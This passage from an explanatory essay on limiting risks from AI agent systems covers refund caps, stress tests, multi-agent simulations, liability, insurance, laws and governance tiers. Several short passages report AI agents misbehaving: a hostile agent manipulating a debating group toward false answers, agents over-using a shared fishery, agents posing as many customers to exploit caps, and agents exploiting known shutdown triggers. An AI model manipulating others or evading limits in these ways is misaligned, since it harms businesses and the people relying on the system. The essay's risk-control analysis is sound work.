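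The shop can do the same with its refund cap. Suppose a false rule reaches all eight cells on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday evening. The total cap is $25,000 a day and resets three times in that period, so the agents can pay out four days' worth, or $100,000. If the shop has only $80,000 in cash, it fails the test. It can then lower the cap below $20,000 a day or pay someone to check on weekends.

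A stress test is only as useful as its scenario. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia got into trouble because it could not get enough short-term funding. A firm may also choose a scenario it expects to pass, so it is better for a regulator, an insurer or at least another department to choose it.

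When a regulator gives many firms the same scenario, it can also see what they have in common. A single retailer can't tell how many others would fail if a popular language model started giving wrong answers.

### Simulating many agents together

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a whole group of agents together. The testers start with few agents and few permitted actions, and let all the agents interact for many rounds in a closed environment.

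Such experiments have already revealed failures that tests of single agents would miss. Reid and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Kraidia and others added one persuasive, hostile agent to a group debating questions. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group moved towards a false answer. In another benchmark, GovSim, agents shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions and no attacker, they used it up quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

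There is less evidence on agents from different developers. In the AI Village, one of the better-known examples, every agent spent more than eight hours on the search for the imaginary mailing list. But the Village is a public experiment with no comparison group, so it can't show whether agents from a single company would have done better.

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, wrote in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test their agents together, and it proposed neutral environments for such tests. Without one, a firm can test with imitations of its partners' agents or copies of its own, as Reid and colleagues suggest, but the results then depend on how closely these substitutes behave like the partners' real agents.

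Simulations also go out of date. A booking agent might pass a test against a few rivals and, six months later, compete with dozens that have learned new strategies. A test can also show that an agent has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, particularly if the agent's owner has a reason to hide it.

The retailer would need 400 years without a cascade to rule out a yearly chance above 0.75%. It could simulate those years, but that would only rule out the risk in the simulation. A simulated cascade is much more informative, because engineers can trace each step and check whether it could happen in the real system. Simulations are therefore better at justifying a limit than at showing that a firm doesn't need one.

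### The worst-case argument

Bank regulators limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower, no matter how safe the borrower seems. Under international rules, a bank's exposure to a single borrower generally can't exceed 25% of its core capital, so one default shouldn't be able to destroy the bank.

The same reasoning works for agents. The firm asks what one failure could destroy and whether it, and anyone else affected, could bear the loss. If they couldn't, it adds limits until they could. Suppose the retailer has £6 million and its payment agents can send out £20 million a day on credit, so one failure could bankrupt it. With a cap of £2 million a day, it could recover from a day's failure, however likely that failure is.

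Taken literally, though, the worst-case argument can justify forbidding almost anything. Suppose the retailer also has a customer service agent that sends e-mail and saves it £1 million a year. The agent could leak customer records, at a cost of £8 million, and the only way to rule this out completely is to withdraw it. The worst-case argument would justify withdrawing the agent however unlikely a leak was. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000 a year, the retailer would give up £1 million a year to avoid an expected loss of £800. If the chance is 1 in 5, the expected loss is £1.6 million a year and withdrawing the agent makes sense.

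Precaution can be a reason against limits as well as for them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong rule of precaution forbids every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. For example, if a retailer withdraws its fraud-detection agents, it might miss the fraud that ruins it.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that it is reasonable to choose between options by their worst outcomes when the chooser can't estimate the probabilities with any confidence, has little to gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The payment cap meets all three conditions as long as the retailer rarely needs to pay more than £2 million in a day. Withdrawing the customer service agent fails the second, since the retailer would lose £1 million a year.

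Someone still has to make some judgement about probability to decide which failures are realistic enough to count. A sensible minimum is to include any failure that engineers can describe step by step using the agents' current permissions, such as a false rule that empties the refund account.

### Liability and insurance

Making a firm pay for the harm its agents do to others gives it a reason to count losses it would otherwise ignore, but only up to what the firm is worth. Suppose a small retailer worth £1 million faces the same 2% chance of a £5 million cascade. It can lose at most £1 million, so it counts the expected loss as £20,000 a year instead of £100,000. A limit that cuts the chance by 80% then saves it only £16,000, so it won't pay £30,000 for one, however strict liability law is.

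Compulsory insurance can fix this. An insurer that has to cover the full loss would charge at least £100,000 a year without the limit and about £20,000 with it, so the retailer would save £80,000 on its premium by spending £30,000. Insurers can also inspect what they insure, as American boiler insurers have done since the 1860s.

Ideally, whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply bears its cost. If the harm comes from a missing spending cap, that is usually the firm using the agent, while the developer is better placed to fix a weakness in the model. Mohanty interviewed people at AI companies and research organisations and found no settled way to divide responsibility among an agent's developers, suppliers and users.

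Proving who caused a loss is also hard. Reid and colleagues describe cases where the records are incomplete, where they are complete but nobody can identify the decisive step, and where no decisive step exists because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Better logs help with incomplete records but not with harm that has no single cause. For harm of that kind, they suggest making named people responsible for particular agents in advance.

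Failures that happen together are harder to insure than independent ones. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 2% chance each year of a £5 million loss, an insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing £100 million, and set its prices accordingly. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and fail together, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe £5 billion at once.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes claims arising from generative AI. A firm whose policy has this exclusion must bear the loss itself or buy separate cover. The exclusion gives the firm a reason to limit its agents but doesn't show which limits would help. Specialist cover can provide more guidance. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, an agent standard whose creators also offer insurance, requires firms to keep a record of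 what each agent did.

### What laws and official guidance require

Legislators can require a limit directly. The market access rule, for example, makes brokers block orders above preset amounts. Most AI law instead requires developers and users to assess risks, keep records and report incidents.

| Law | Duties to limit or control | Duties to document or report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
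| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | People must be able to oversee the system and stop it | Technical documents, risk assessments and logs | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers must reduce serious risks, largely by means they choose | Model evaluations and reports of serious incidents | August 2025 |
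| New York's RAISE Act, large developers of the most powerful models | No set limit on what an agent may do | A published safety framework and prompt reports of serious incidents | January 2027 |

The duty to let people stop a high-risk system comes closest to a preventive limit, but the system might still act too quickly for anyone to stop it in time. Refunds aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so that part of the law probably wouldn't cover the shop's 40 agents. The New York law applies to the company that develops the model, which usually doesn't decide how much a shop's agents can pay out.

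Documentation requirements can still lead to limits. A firm that has to write down the worst harm its agents could do may notice a missing cap, and investigators can use its logs after a failure. But people can complete the paperwork without finding the gap, as Knight Capital's staff did when they reviewed its controls.

Official guidance is more specific about limits, but firms can ignore it. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises firms to restrict an agent's tools and data before deploying it. The Australian Signals Directorate, with partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* the same year. Mohanty wants AI laboratories and large users of agents to make voluntary commitments that outsiders verify, which would be a step between guidance and law.

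### Who can impose each limit

For each control, Reid and colleagues ask who can impose it, and the answer depends on which of three governance tiers a system belongs to. The Australian government funded their August 2026 study but has not committed to acting on it.

| Tier | Who can impose limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation alone | Narrow permissions, caps on spending and on new agents, automatic shutdown of an agent's helpers |
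| Several organisations share a system under agreed rules | The organisations together, or whoever runs the platform | Quotas on shared resources, delays before a deal becomes final, joint tests |
| Open environments with no common authority | Each firm for its own agents, and public or voluntary bodies for the rest | Verified identities, signed tools, a way to halt activity across platforms |

The shop can introduce its refund cap, cells and holding periods without anyone's permission, because they all belong to the first tier. But the shop may be in a higher tier than it thinks. If a customer sends an agent to make a complaint, the system then includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern.

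Some limits in the second tier work only if everyone accepts them. Suppose the shop and a rival share a supplier's service that can answer 1,000 requests a day. If the shop holds its own agents to 300, the rival's agents can use the other 700. Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail in such cases and recommend that the shared system enforce quotas. They also want to keep the exact conditions that trigger an automatic stop secret, so that agents can't exploit them.

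Organisations also have to agree on what a limit means. In one of the study's examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for 7 March. The buyer means bags, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July, because the two firms use different units and date formats. A cap of 20 units per order would not catch this mistake.

In an open environment, a business may be unable to enforce even a simple cap by itself. If a shop limits refunds to $100 per customer, the limit offers little protection when one agent can pose as 50 customers and collect $5,000. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. The shop could ask every customer for proof of identity, but a widely trusted way to tie agents to the people behind them would need shared standards and probably public money.

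Reid and colleagues think the methods for halting a failure across many platforms are mostly well understood, since stock exchanges already have circuit breakers and software registries can withdraw a bad version. But no standards body has brought the operators together to agree on how to use these methods. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone else's agents to contain a failure.
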